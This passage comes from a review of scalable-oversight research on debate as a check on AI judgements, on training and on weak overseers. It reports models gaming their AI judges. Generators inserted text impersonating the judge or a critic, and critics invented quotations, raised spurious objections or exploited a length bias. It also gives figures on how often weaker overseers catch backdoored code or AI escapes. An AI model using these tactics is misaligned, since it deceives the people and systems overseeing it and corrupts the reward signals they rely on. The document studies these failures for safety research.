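Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked their claims instead of just summarising them. In the critic-judge pairs where the critic didn't help, judges checked much less once they had a critique. There were only five pairs, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

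Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. If the same is true of human judges, they could read only a single critique, which at 100 words in the format of Carro and colleagues would take about 25 seconds, compared with two and a half minutes for a full debate. But the judges in the experiment that removed rebuttals were all AI models, so it provides no direct evidence about how much time human judges would save.

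### Debate as a training signal

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments have used it only to help a judge assess finished answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate to solve competition-style maths problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward.

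A single Gemini model wrote a solution as the generator and attacked it as the critic. A weaker Gemini model then judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward r was the share of favourable verdicts, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with no critic, and also with a reward based on the known answers.

Without a critic, the generator soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such text. Its rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

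| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the AI judge alone and the known answers. It raised peak accuracy by only two points, but accuracy then stayed near the peak instead of falling. This is valuable for tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

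The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes properly. When they made the judge weaker, the critic learned to invent quotations and claim that the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator reply largely restored its accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train their models, so rebuttals may still help defend against tactics that emerge in training.

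In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Debate can therefore improve a model's answers even as the debates themselves get worse. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the critic as an overseer after training.

Except in the comparison run, Kenton and colleagues used known answers only to measure the results. The experiment shows that an AI critic can make AI judgements more reliable, but it can't show how much human work the critic would save, because no person judged the debates. Debate took more training steps than using the judge alone, partly because half of each batch trained the critic.

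### When the overseer is much weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens to oversight as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They measured ability with *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which the chance that a player wins depends on the difference between the two ratings:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

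Each model in the study had a general rating, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other chatbots, and separate ratings as overseer and opponent in four games. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the overseer wins one time in eleven. The researchers estimated how the game ratings change with the general rating, then calculated the overseer's chances when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher.

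| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate has a far higher success rate than the other games, but its judge barely beats chance, because picking a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. Success falls further as the gap widens, though in debate it levels off at about 50 per cent.

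These estimates already account for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Shorter steps make each game easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, all three succeed only 73 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the overseer the best chance of success.

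The way ratings change with ability is more encouraging for debate. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, extra ability helped opponents more than it helped overseers, mainly because opponents produced working harmful changes more often, not because they hid them better. But a human judge doesn't become more capable with each new generation of AI, so people would depend on AI assistance to keep up.

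All the players were language models, and the study involved no human judging time. The opponents misbehaved because they were instructed to. The estimates extrapolate from simple games, so they are better evidence about how oversight's success rate changes with the gap than about what that rate would be in real use.

### From answers to actions

None of these experiments used debate to train an agent that acts step by step in an environment, or to check such an agent's actions before they take effect. The wargames are the closest in subject, but they take place in a story generated by another model and involve no debate. Code review is more similar in form, because someone can inspect a program before running it and delay the run until the review is finished.

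*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) used debate for questions about images, and notes that tasks with actions in a complex environment would need different rules. Debate also requires many calls to AI models for each verdict, which is expensive when the models are large. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops a method with statistical guarantees for overseeing agents while they act, but it builds on techniques for making agents cautious, not on debate.

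Dangerous actions are also much rarer than the wrong answers in these experiments, so an accuracy that is useful for choosing between two answers can be far too low for screening actions. Suppose an overseer judges both safe and dangerous actions correctly 75 per cent of the time, which was the accuracy of the most confident human judges in Carro and colleagues' study. At Pong's rate of one catastrophe in 166 observations, 100 of every 16,600 proposed actions would be catastrophic. The overseer would let through 25 of the catastrophic actions and block over 4,100 harmless ones.

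Harm that builds up over several steps is also harder to judge than a single answer, because the judge would have to read the agent's whole record, which can be much longer than a maths solution. Some actions have no known right answer, because their effects depend on how people respond.

Debate can save time only where judging without it is slow. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that court staff usually need about four minutes to review a case for a default judgment (a ruling against someone who hasn't responded). A debate that takes two and a half minutes to read could therefore save them at most about a minute and a half on a typical case.

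*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce published AI research. Each attempt has hundreds of items to grade, and in preliminary trials experts took tens of hours to grade a single attempt. If critics could reliably direct an expert to the few doubtful items, one expert could grade many more attempts, but experiments on debate have not yet measured this saving.
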